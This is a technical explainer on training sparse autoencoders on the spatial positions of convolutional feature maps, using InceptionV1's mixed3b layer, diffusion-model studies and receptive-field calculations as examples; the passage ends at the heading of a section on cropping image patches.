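# Treating spatial positions of convolutional feature maps as training samples for sparse autoencoders

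## Feature maps, sparse autoencoders and the choice of a training sample

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each vector of activity as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers hope people can name more easily than the raw numbers. Most SAE work has dealt with language models, which produce one vector for each word or piece of a word. A convolutional image classifier produces a grid of vectors for each image, and researchers usually treat each cell of that grid as a separate training sample.

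### The output of a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer turns one grid of numbers into another. Its weights come as a set of small windows, or kernels. The layer places a kernel over one location of the input, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative total by zero (this last step has the name ReLU). Then it does the same at the next location. For an input $x$, the result of kernel number $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

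$$y_{i,j,c} = \max\Big(0,\; b_c + \sum_{u,v,c'} K^{(c)}_{u,v,c'}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c'}\Big),$$

where $u$ and $v$ run over the window and $c'$ over the channels of the input. The weights $K^{(c)}$ do not depend on $i$ or $j$, so a kernel that detects a vertical edge in the top left corner detects it in the centre as well.

Each kernel produces one channel, a grid of numbers with height $H$ and width $W$, so $C$ kernels produce $C$ channels. Together, these channels form the feature map for one image. A position is one cell of the $H$ by $W$ grid, and the $C$ numbers at that position, one from each channel, are its channel vector.

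The running example is the layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network, which takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels. The feature map at mixed3b is 28×28×480, so each image gives 784 positions with 480 numbers at each, or 376,320 numbers in total.

Mixed3b is a block of several convolutions. The chapter *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* in Dive into Deep Learning describes this design as four parallel branches. Three apply convolutions with windows of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, and the fourth takes the maximum over a 3×3 window before a 1×1 convolution. Padding keeps the height and width of all four outputs equal, so the block can stack them along the channel dimension. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, in that order. The channel vector at each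 position therefore combines outputs computed with windows of different sizes around that position.

### Channels, directions and superposition

The simplest way to study such a layer is to ask what each channel responds to. (Papers on InceptionV1 call a channel a "neuron", meaning the same unit at all positions.) For some channels this works well. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes InceptionV1 units that respond to curves of a particular orientation and fire at only 10% of spatial positions. On a 28×28 grid that would be about 78 of the 784 positions.

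Other channels are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Channel 359 in mixed3b is a milder case, responding to curves in two very different orientations. Polysemantic neurons were a known obstacle for the Circuits project, the attempt to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 described in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020). Tracing a channel's connections to the next layer explains little if the channel represents three things at once.

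The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. A channel vector of mixed3b is a point in a space with 480 dimensions, one for each channel. On this hypothesis, the network represents each feature, such as "a curve that opens to the left", by a direction in that space, and it stores many more features than there are dimensions. At most 480 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, and a vector that contains one feature also has a small component along many others. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*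 (2024, reissued 2026), relate the idea to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has components.

If directions are crowded like this, most of them cannot line up with a single channel, so channels become polysemantic. But channels can also be polysemantic without crowding. Suppose there are two channels and two features, and the features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so they are not crowded, yet each channel responds to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about rotations in general. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give correlations in natural data and random dropout during training as other possible causes of polysemantic channels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes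 superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

For convolutional networks, there is at least direct evidence that one channel can carry separable signals. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in CNNs* (Hesse et al., 2025), as summarised in *Spectral Superposition* (2026), splits a polysemantic channel into several channels with one concept each, using the different patterns in earlier layers that feed it. This is evidence of mixing, but again not of crowding. An SAE is a reasonable tool in both cases because it requires features to lie along directions, and crowding affects how many directions it has to find.

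### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be one sample, here a channel vector with $C$ entries. In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly adapted, the SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

The first formula is the encoder, which produces the code $z$, a list of $m$ numbers, each of which is the activation of one latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The second formula is the decoder, which multiplies each atom $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in channel space) by its latent's activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights to make the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ small on average over the samples.

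An SAE normally has more atoms than the feature map has channels. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used eight times as many by default for mixed3b, which comes to 3,840 for the full 480 channels. With so many atoms, the same vector can be written exactly in infinitely many ways, so codes are selected for sparsity as well as low error. Classical sparse coding runs a separate optimisation to find the best code for every sample. The encoder of an SAE computes the code in a single pass, which takes much less compute but can miss the best code.

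**The L1 penalty.** The older method adds the sum of the activations to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

Counting the active latents would be more direct, but the count does not change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 sum does provide one. However, halving every activation and doubling the length of every atom halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The standard fix is to hold every atom at length 1, but Gorton instead let the lengths vary and scaled the activations by them. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which is harder to fix. Because the penalty depends on the size of an activation as well as its presence, the SAE underestimates the activations of latents that are clearly present.

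The weight $\lambda$ also affects which atoms appear. When Gorton decomposed channel 359 of mixed3b, the SAE gave mainly three latents: one for each of the two curve orientations, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger $\lambda$. The maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, and those of the two single-curve latents rose. Gorton presents the paper as a very early report based on examples, without a systematic test.

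A TopK SAE drops the penalty, which removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes. It computes all $m$ values, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ fixes the sparsity directly. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used $k=32$ for the layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which come right after mixed3b. A known problem in SAEs is dead latents, which never or almost never become active. Barez and colleagues cite shares of 10 to 50% in poorly tuned SAEs. TopK training usually includes an extra loss term that makes dead latents reconstruct the error the active ones leave, which gives them a gradient again.

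**BatchTopK.** A plain patch of sky probably needs fewer latents than a face, but TopK gives both the same number. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ samples, so that each sample has $k$ active latents on average. Bussmann and colleagues tested it on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and found lower reconstruction error than with TopK at the same average sparsity. Some samples used a single latent and others more than 80. During training, the code of one sample depends on the other samples in its batch. To remove this dependence after training, they use a fixed threshold instead, equal to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

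In all of these methods, the learned dictionary depends on the random seed, which matters when comparing dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and training data but different seeds often share fewer than half of their atoms. They find that frequent and clear features are more stable.

### An example with two channels and three atoms

Suppose a layer has only two channels, and an SAE has learned three atoms of length 1:

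$$d_1=(1,\,0), \qquad d_2=(0,\,1), \qquad d_3=(0.6,\,0.8).$$

The first channel is active when either atom 1 or atom 3 is present, so it is a small example of a polysemantic channel. With the decoder bias set to zero, the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct the sample $x=(3,4)$ exactly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. The L1 penalty favours the second code, which uses only one atom, because its entries sum to 5 rather than 7.

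With $\lambda=1$, the best code lowers the third latent from 5 to 4.5, a reduction called shrinkage. The reconstruction becomes (2.7, 3.6), with an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5. The total is 4.75, which is lower than the exact code's total of 5.

Suppose a TopK encoder projects $x$ onto each atom, which gives 3, 4 and 5. Keeping all three would reconstruct (6, 8), twice the true vector, because the atoms are not all orthogonal. With $k=1$, TopK keeps only the 5 and the reconstruction is exact.

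Illustrating BatchTopK requires a second sample, say (0, 1), for which the same encoder gives 0, 1 and 0.8. With two samples and $k=1$, the budget is two activations. The two largest of the six values, 5 and 4, both belong to the first sample. The second sample therefore gets no activations and is reconstructed as (0, 0), while the first is reconstructed as (3, 8), which is worse than before. Training should discourage this outcome because it raises the loss, and results on language models suggest that letting the number of activations vary between samples helps in practice. But the example shows that a weak vector can lose activations to a strong one in the same batch.

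### What is one sample?

The formulas above take one sample $x$ as given. An SAE takes a list of vectors, but a convolutional layer outputs a grid of vectors for each image, and the formulas do not specify how to turn these grids into a list.

One could treat the entire feature map of mixed3b as a single vector of 376,320 numbers. An SAE with eight times as many latents would then need more than a trillion encoder weights, and it would have to learn a left-opening curve separately at every position where one can occur. Averaging each channel over the grid reduces the sample to 480 numbers per image but discards all information about position. A block of 3×3 positions has 4,320 numbers and keeps some of the local arrangement. The smallest choice is the channel vector at one position, for which the encoder needs about 1.8 million weights.

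Both studies of InceptionV1 treat each spatial position as a training sample. Gorton describes the layer's output as a grid of activation vectors that correspond to image positions, and Bozoukov states that an activation vector in a convolutional network is one grid position. The sample can include all of the layer's channels or only some of them. Gorton first trained on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b alone, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. But in SAEs trained later on all the branches together, some features had about 80% of their weight on the 5×5 branch, some had almost none, and many seemed to be spread across branches. The full vector of 480 channels is therefore the safer sample.

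Flattening cuts each feature map into its channel vectors and drops their coordinates. At mixed3b, this yields 784 samples from one image, but neighbouring samples depend on overlapping parts of the image and tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 784 vectors from different images. The usual loss also scores each vector separately. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss for a vision transformer's image patches, which form a similar grid, stays the same when the patches and their codes are rearranged together. Because the same encoder is applied at every position, the codes do shift with the feature map's contents. Each atom covers only one position, whereas convolutional sparse coding, a signal-processing method, learns atoms that span several.

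## From feature map to list of samples

Studies that treat each position as a sample follow nearly the same procedure. Researchers run N images through the network up to the chosen layer and keep the feature maps as an array of size N×H×W×C. They reshape this array into a table with N·H·W rows and C columns, shuffle the rows, and train the SAE on batches of them. After training, they run the SAE on every position of a new image's feature map and arrange the codes in the same spatial grid.

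### The reshape and the way back

Each row of the table is one channel vector. Counting from zero, the channel vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of image $n$ goes to row

$$r = (n \cdot H + i)\cdot W + j .$$

At mixed3b, the vector at row 10 and column 5 of image 2 becomes row $r$ = 2·784 + 10·28 + 5 = 1,853. Division recovers $n$, $i$ and $j$ from $r$, so the reshape loses no information. The next step loses the coordinates, because shuffling destroys the order and the SAE receives only the 480 numbers in each row, without the row's number.

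Some libraries, including PyTorch, put the channels before the height and width, so a programmer has to move the channel axis to the end before reshaping. Otherwise the first row holds 480 values of a single channel from successive positions, and the program raises no error because the table still has the right size.

The list of samples is easy to turn back into a feature map because the positions of a new image don't need to be shuffled. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write the code map as $S_{ij} = \text{ENC}(x_{ij})$, with the same encoder at every position. Each latent then has its own H by W grid of activations, which they enlarge to the size of the image and overlay as a heat map. The same decoder is also applied at every position. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, give pseudocode that flattens a feature map, encodes each row, changes selected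 latents, decodes, and reshapes the result to the original height and width. The network then continues from the altered feature map.

### An autoencoder of 1×1 convolutions

A convolution with a 1×1 window looks at one position at a time. The sum over the window in the general formula disappears, leaving only the sum over channels:

$$z_{i,j,l} = \sigma\Big(b_l + \sum_{c} W_{l,c}\, x_{i,j,c}\Big).$$

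This is the SAE's encoder at position $(i,j)$, with $l$ numbering the latents. The decoder is a second 1×1 convolution, from $m$ latents back to $C$ channels. A flattened SAE is therefore a two-layer convolutional network, and with an L1 penalty its loss over a set of feature maps is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\lVert x_{n,i,j}-\hat{x}_{n,i,j}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_l |z_{n,i,j,l}|\Big).$$

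The sum has one term for each row of the table, and the order of the terms doesn't matter. TopK also fits this description because it selects latents at each position separately. BatchTopK fits it only after training, when a fixed threshold replaces the budget shared across the batch.

Keeping the feature maps whole would therefore not help by itself. A 1×1 autoencoder trained on complete 28×28 grids minimises the same summed loss as one trained on individual positions, and it also ignores how the positions are arranged. To use neighbouring positions, the autoencoder needs an encoder or decoder kernel that covers them, or a loss term that connects them.

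Shuffling changes the make-up of a batch. Without it, a batch of 4,096 vectors holds a little more than five complete feature maps from mixed3b, whereas a shuffled batch of the same size can draw on thousands of images. Both kinds of batch give the same gradient on average, but vectors from one image tend to resemble each other, so a batch from about five images gives a noisier estimate of that gradient.

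### Storage at mixed3b

The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images. With 784 positions each, they yield about 1.0 billion channel vectors. A vector of 480 numbers takes 960 bytes at two bytes per number, so storing all of them takes about 0.96 TB, or twice that at four bytes per number.

The feature map of a single image takes about 0.75 MB. The uncompressed input, at one byte per colour value, takes 224·224·3 = 150,528 bytes, a fifth of that. Storing the images and recomputing the feature maps on every pass therefore saves disk space but requires running the network again each time. Keeping only some of the positions also saves space. Gorton sampled 10 per image, which would reduce the table to about 12 GB for all 480 channels.

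### Pooled vectors and whole feature maps

With the other possible samples, one can read different things from the resulting code. The sizes below are for mixed3b and the ImageNet training set.

| Sample | Numbers per sample | Number of samples | Meaning of an active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled vector per image | 480 | 1.28 million | A pattern occurs somewhere in the image |
| One whole feature map | 376,320 | 1.28 million | A particular arrangement occurs at particular positions |
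| One channel vector per position | 480 | 1.0 billion | A pattern occurs at this position |

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) pools the feature maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. The network that removes the noise is a U-Net, in which the grid shrinks to a narrow middle part, the bottleneck, and then grows again. One of the layers examined, up_ft1, has 1,280 channels on a 32×32 grid, so pooling turns its 1,024 channel vectors into one vector of 1,280 numbers. The SAE had 81,920 latents, of which 32 were active per image.

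This choice suited their question of how finely each layer distinguishes kinds of images. On a dataset of cat and dog photographs, the latents for up_ft1 tended to respond to particular breeds. They measured this by calculating how much the class labels varied among the ten images that activated a latent most. The bottleneck latents instead grouped images whose main objects were placed similarly against the background. So although pooling removes the grid, some information about layout can survive in the channel values if the network has encoded it there.

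A pooled code cannot show where a pattern occurs or how many times, and it can also contain the wrong pattern. Take the three atoms from the earlier example, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose an image has two positions, one with the vector (3, 0) and the other with (0, 4). Encoding each position separately gives atom 1 at the first and atom 2 at the second. The average of the two vectors is (1.5, 2), which is 2.5 times atom 3. A TopK encoder with $k=1$ would therefore select atom 3, which is present at neither position. An SAE trained on pooled vectors would learn different atoms, but different sets of local patterns could still have the same average.

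Averaging after encoding avoids this problem. Surkov and colleagues average each latent's code map over the grid to find the images in which that latent is most active. The map remains available, whereas it cannot be recovered from a pooled code.

A sample that consists of the whole feature map keeps everything, including arrangements such as an eye above a mouth, but it leaves little data per dimension. ImageNet would supply about 3.4 samples for each of the 376,320 dimensions, against some 2 million per dimension for the channel vectors at single positions. The second figure overstates the advantage of flattening, since the 784 vectors from an image are far from independent. Comparing two images that show the same object at different positions would also be awkward, since different latents would respond in each.

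### Flattening before sparse autoencoders

Researchers were flattening feature maps several years before they trained SAEs on them. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the channel vectors of a set of images into the same table and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This method approximates a table $A$ without negative entries by a product of two smaller ones,

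$$A \approx S P, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0,$$

where each of the $k$ rows of $P$ is a direction in channel space and each row of $S$ gives the strengths of those directions at one position. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so NMF applies to them directly. Collins and colleagues already stated what the reshape costs. They called the table a "bag of features", because one can permute its rows without affecting the factorisation.

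Reshaping each column of $S$ then gave one heat map per image. On photographs of a gymnast, the heat map for a single direction covered most of her body. With two directions, the midsection separated from the limbs. With three, the arms separated from the legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The image sets were tiny by SAE standards, with 5 to 41 images each. The directions still matched object parts across changes of pose, even though the factorisation had no information about which positions were adjacent. The heat maps were coarse because the deepest layers have few positions.

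Collins and colleagues believed that nobody had applied NMF to the activations of a trained network before. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) credits the same idea to an interface that Olah and others published in the same year as Collins and colleagues' paper. Zhang and colleagues treat all positions alike because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so the vectors at different positions describe different regions of the image after equivalent processing. This justifies a shared dictionary but does not make the vectors independent, and Zhang and colleagues call the regions correlated.

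They worked with the last feature map of ResNet50, an image classifier that averages this map over all positions and then applies a linear layer. Write $w$ and $b$ for that layer's weights and constant for one class, and $U$ for the part of $A$ that the factorisation misses. Since $A = SP + U$ and averaging is linear, the score of the class is

$$\text{mean}(A)\,w + b = \text{mean}(S)\,P\,w + \text{mean}(U)\,w + b .$$

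Each direction therefore makes a definite contribution to the class score, and $S$ still shows where in the image that contribution comes from. This exact split depends on the layers above being linear. At mixed3b, which has many nonlinear layers above it, one could only approximate the split.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with two other factorisations of the same table, using 5 to 50 directions and images from one class at a time. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative values, reproduced the network's predictions best, with NMF close behind. K-means clustering did worst. It assigns each position to a single cluster centre, so its code has one active entry and doesn't record how strong the activation is. Human subjects found the NMF directions the most interpretable. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* still used the table for PCA and NMF in 2024. The review *Concept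 Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes the result of such methods as pixelwise linear models with one channels-by-concepts matrix per layer, which is equivalent to the 1×1 decoder.

SAEs use the same table but factorise it differently. NMF as used here has far fewer directions than channels, and it computes the strengths by optimisation, whereas an SAE computes them in a single pass. Gorton's 2024 study of InceptionV1 brought SAEs to convolutional classifiers. SAE work on diffusion models started at about the same time and has produced much larger sets of samples.

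### Samples from diffusion models

Cywiński and Deja wanted to remove chosen styles and objects from what Stable Diffusion 1.5 can generate. They define a training sample as the vector at one position, "disregarding the information about its spatial position". Each feature map has 16×16 positions with 1,280 numbers each, so it gives 256 samples. They used 81,600 prompts and kept the feature map from each of 50 denoising steps, which gave about 1.04 billion vectors for each of the two blocks they studied. At two bytes per number, that is 2.7 TB per block. Five passes over one block's vectors took under 28 hours on a single graphics card, so storage may well be a tighter limit than computing time. They list storage among the drawbacks of their method.

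Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in a single step. They used 1.5 million prompts and the same grid of 16×16 positions, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Each sample is a block's output minus its input at one position. The dataset has little more than a third as many vectors as Cywiński and Deja's, but they come from 18 times as many prompts. Cywiński and Deja's dataset repeats each image over 50 steps, and Surkov and colleagues found that codes at consecutive steps remain very similar for most of the denoising process. A billion such vectors probably contain less variety than one would expect from their number, even before accounting for similarity between positions.

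Encoding each position separately allows local edits that a pooled code would not. Surkov and colleagues built a tool that lets a user paint over part of an image, then adds a latent's atom to the block's output at only the painted positions. With latents from one late block, they could change the texture of a region while leaving the rest of the image largely unchanged.

Unlike the vectors of mixed3b, the vectors in both studies came from blocks that contain attention, which lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at all others. Surkov and colleagues describe their blocks as stacks of layers that attend to every position and to the text prompt. A single vector can therefore carry information from the entire image, whereas a channel vector at mixed3b depends on a limited region. Success with flattening in these U-Nets is weaker evidence that it would work in purely convolutional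 layers than it might seem, because attention may already have brought the wider context into each vector.

Dropping the coordinates does not necessarily remove positional information from the SAE's input, because the network may have encoded much of it in the vectors themselves. Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the row and column of a single vector at the input of each block. Accuracy was between 95.6% and 99.4%, although the model has no explicit encoding of position. Consistent with this, some latents in the middle block were active mainly in certain places, such as along the border of the image.

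An SAE could also be given the coordinates instead of dropping them. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained one SAE on four attention blocks and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL 1.0. Each sample is still a single position, but the encoder also receives the block, through a small adapter for each block, and the denoising step, through a step-dependent constant added for each latent. The fraction of variance left unexplained was 0.40, against 0.49 for four separate SAEs from the earlier one-step setting, although the comparison is not strictly like for like because those SAEs were tested under their own conditions. A constant that depends on row and column would be just as easy to add, but *SharedSAE* does not include one.

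### A shared budget for busy and empty positions

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so when feature maps are flattened, patches of blank wall share one budget with eyes and lettering. Cywiński and Deja trained with BatchTopK, using an average of 32 latents per vector and batches of 4,096 vectors, which gives a budget of 131,072 activations per batch.

Suppose half of the positions in a batch are nearly empty and activate 8 latents each. Each busy position then gets 56. If only a quarter are nearly empty and still activate 8 each, the busy positions get 40. The same vector can thus receive a different code depending on the other positions in the batch. Shuffling keeps this effect small. If half of all positions are nearly empty, their share in a random batch of 4,096 will rarely differ from one half by more than two percentage points. An unshuffled batch of that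 size would contain only 16 feature maps of 256 positions each, so a few photographs with plain backgrounds could considerably change the number of latents left for the other positions.

In the earlier example with two samples, the weak vector lost its activations to the strong one. The training loss does little to prevent this, because entirely leaving out a vector a tenth as long as another adds only a hundredth as much squared error.

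The trained SAEs averaged 8,192 active latents per image, which follows from 256 positions with an average of 32 latents each, but individual images used notably more or fewer. Central regions received more latents than backgrounds, which Cywiński and Deja relate to the photographs on which Stable Diffusion was trained. They don't explain why the corners were also often active. When they apply the SAE, they hold $k$ constant, and their pseudocode selects the largest activations separately at each position. A blank patch of wall that had perhaps 8 active latents during training then gets 32, including those that the shared budget would have excluded.

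## Receptive field size and what one channel vector contains

A flattened SAE handles one position at a time, but the channel vector at that position summarises a region of the image much larger than one grid cell. This region, the receptive field, contains every pixel that can affect the vector. Its size depends only on the kernel sizes and strides of the layers below, so one can calculate it without running the network.

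### The recursion

The calculation tracks two numbers through the network, the width $r$ of the receptive field and the grid step $j$, both in pixels. At the input image both equal 1. A layer with kernel size $k$ and stride $s$ (how many positions the kernel moves between one output and the next) changes them as follows:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = j \cdot s .$$

A kernel of width $k$ covers $k$ neighbouring positions whose centres are $j$ pixels apart. The two outermost centres are $(k-1)j$ pixels apart, so the receptive field grows by $(k-1)j$ pixels. A stride of 2 keeps every second position, which doubles $j$ for later layers.

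Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve the recursion for a whole stack of layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

The formula does not include padding. When several paths lead to the same output, as in an Inception block, the widest path determines $r$ if all paths have the same centre.

The receptive field sizes below follow from the kernel sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list for InceptionV1. For the Inception blocks, the table uses the 5×5 branch because it has the largest receptive field. The 1×1 convolutions inside the blocks don't enlarge the receptive field.

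| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Grid step $j$ | Receptive field $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| mixed3a | 5 | 1 | 8 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 5 | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 16 | 107 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 5 each | 1 | 16 | 171, 235, 299, 363, 427 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 32 | 459 |
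| mixed5a, mixed5b | 5 each | 1 | 32 | 587, 715 |

All four branches of mixed3b start from mixed3a's 59-pixel receptive field. The 1×1 branch keeps that width. The 3×3 branch and the pooling branch, which also uses a 3×3 window, each add 2·8 = 16 pixels and reach 75. The 5×5 branch adds 4·8 = 32 pixels and reaches 91.

### Windows of three sizes in one vector

A channel vector at mixed3b therefore has 128 channels with a 59-pixel window, 256 with a 75-pixel window and 96 with a 91-pixel window, all with the same centre. The SAE treats all 480 values alike. Many of the features Gorton found are spread across branches, so a single latent can combine evidence from windows of different sizes. The features with most of their weight on the 5×5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors, which fits the idea that a longer stretch of contour helps identify a curve.

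The windows also affect how one should read a code map laid over the image. Each cell of the map covers 8×8 pixels, but the vector behind it can depend on 91×91 pixels, about 130 times the area. A bright cell marks the centre of a window, and the pattern that activated the latent may extend well beyond the cell. So although an atom of a flattened SAE occupies a single position, it can represent a pattern several cells wide. (A kernel covering 3×3 positions would widen the window only from 91 to 107 pixels.)

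### How much neighbouring windows overlap

Neighbouring 91-pixel windows at mixed3b are 8 pixels apart, so they share 83 of the 91 pixels in their width, or 91%. Diagonal neighbours share 83% of their area. Two windows don't overlap if they are at least 12 grid steps (96 pixels) apart along one axis. A row of 28 positions has room for three such windows, for example at columns 0, 12 and 24, so at most 9 of the 784 positions can be chosen without any two windows overlapping. Gorton's 10 positions per image must therefore include at least one overlapping pair. The window of a position in the middle of the grid overlaps those of 528 other positions.

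Araujo and colleagues point out that windows near the border extend past the image into the padding, so even the figure of 9 is generous. At mixed3b, only 17 of the 28 positions along each axis have a 91-pixel window entirely inside the image, which leaves 289 positions with complete windows. At most four of those windows can fit without overlapping. The vectors at the other 495 positions depend partly on zeros from the padding.

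From mixed4b onwards, the receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel image, although a corner position's receptive field does not reach the opposite edge until mixed5a. At mixed5b, the receptive field extends 357 pixels to each side of its centre, so all 49 positions cover the entire image. Their vectors still differ because each position weights the same pixels differently. Overlap between receptive fields makes vectors from one image more similar, but the degree of similarity also depends on these weights and on the image.

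### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The recursion gives the theoretical receptive field, which counts a pixel with a tiny influence the same as one that dominates the result. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) introduced the effective receptive field, the region of pixels whose influence is not negligible. The paper measures influence by the partial derivative $\partial y / \partial x$, the rate at which an output $y$ changes with a pixel $x$. A single backward pass computes this derivative for all pixels when the gradient is set to 1 at the central position of the output and to 0 elsewhere.

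Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths connect them to the output. Take three layers in one dimension, each with a kernel of width 3 whose weights all equal 1. The window is 7 pixels wide, and the number of paths from each pixel to the output is

$$1,\; 3,\; 6,\; 7,\; 6,\; 3,\; 1 .$$

In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. As the number of layers $n$ grows, the distribution approaches a Gaussian with standard deviation

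$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

Going from 10 to 40 layers of 3×3 kernels widens the theoretical field from 21 to 81 positions, but $\sigma$ only doubles, from 2.6 to 5.2, so the effective field fills a smaller share of the theoretical field as depth increases. Luo and colleagues derived this for networks without nonlinearities, with equal or random weights. In simulations with random weights and ReLU, the effective field stayed close to Gaussian.

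A rough estimate for InceptionV1 multiplies each layer's contribution to $\sigma^2$ by the square of the grid step at its input. Along the widest path to mixed3b, this gives $\sigma^2 \approx 284$, or $\sigma$ of about 17 pixels, so $\pm 2\sigma$ covers about 67 of the 91 pixels. For mixed5b, $\sigma$ is about 85 pixels, and the same range covers 338 of 715. The estimate treats max pooling as averaging and ignores how training changes the weights. It also ignores the narrower branches, which concentrate influence further toward the center. The outermost 8 pixels on each side of the 91-pixel window reach the vector through only 32 of the 256 channels of mixed3a. Still, the estimate suggests that the theoretical field approximates the region that influences the vector fairly well at mixed3b but poorly at mixed5b.

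### Measurements on trained networks

Training changes the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a network with a theoretical field of 505 pixels to label the parts of street scenes. Training increased the diameter of its effective field from about 100 pixels to almost 150.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, measured the effective receptive fields of nine ResNet-family classifiers trained on ImageNet. They computed the gradient of the central position in the last feature map, averaged it over channels and many bird photographs, and fitted a Gaussian to the result. The theoretical fields ranged from 427 to 1,451 pixels, while the standard deviations of the fitted Gaussians ranged from 57 to 97 pixels. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are at opposite ends of the theoretical range, yet both had a standard deviation of a little over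 60 pixels. So the effective field stopped growing with depth, whereas the formula predicts that it grows with the square root of depth.

These fields are small compared with the theoretical ones, but not compared with the image. With $\sigma = 60$, a pixel at the edge of a 224-pixel-wide image, 112 pixels from the centre, has about a sixth of the central pixel's influence. A late channel vector in such a network therefore draws on much of the image, giving more weight to pixels near its own position.

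Kim and colleagues also found a checkerboard pattern within the Gaussian, so even adjacent pixels can differ considerably in influence. They traced it to odd-sized kernels with stride 2, which use some pixels more often than others. InceptionV1 has three such layers before mixed3b, so it probably has the pattern too.

Another measure of the effective field is the size of the smallest central rectangle that contains a given share of the total influence. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) uses this measure for the last feature map, with 50 ImageNet photographs enlarged to 1024×1024 pixels, and *FFNet* (2024) repeats the procedure for other networks.

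| Network | Type | Area with 50% of influence | Area with 99% of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3×3 kernels | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3×3 kernels | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7×7 kernels | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| RepLKNet-31 | kernels up to 31×31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |
| DeiT-B | transformer with attention across the whole image | 24.5% | 98.3% |

For ResNet-101, half of the influence comes from a square about 183 pixels wide, although the theoretical field covers nearly the whole enlarged image. Larger kernels widen the effective field much more than extra layers do, and they can also change its shape. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) find a small, nearly Gaussian field in ResNet-101 but wide, non-Gaussian fields in two large-kernel networks. In such networks, a pixel's distance from the centre is a less reliable guide to its influence.

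### Cropping image patches to display a latent

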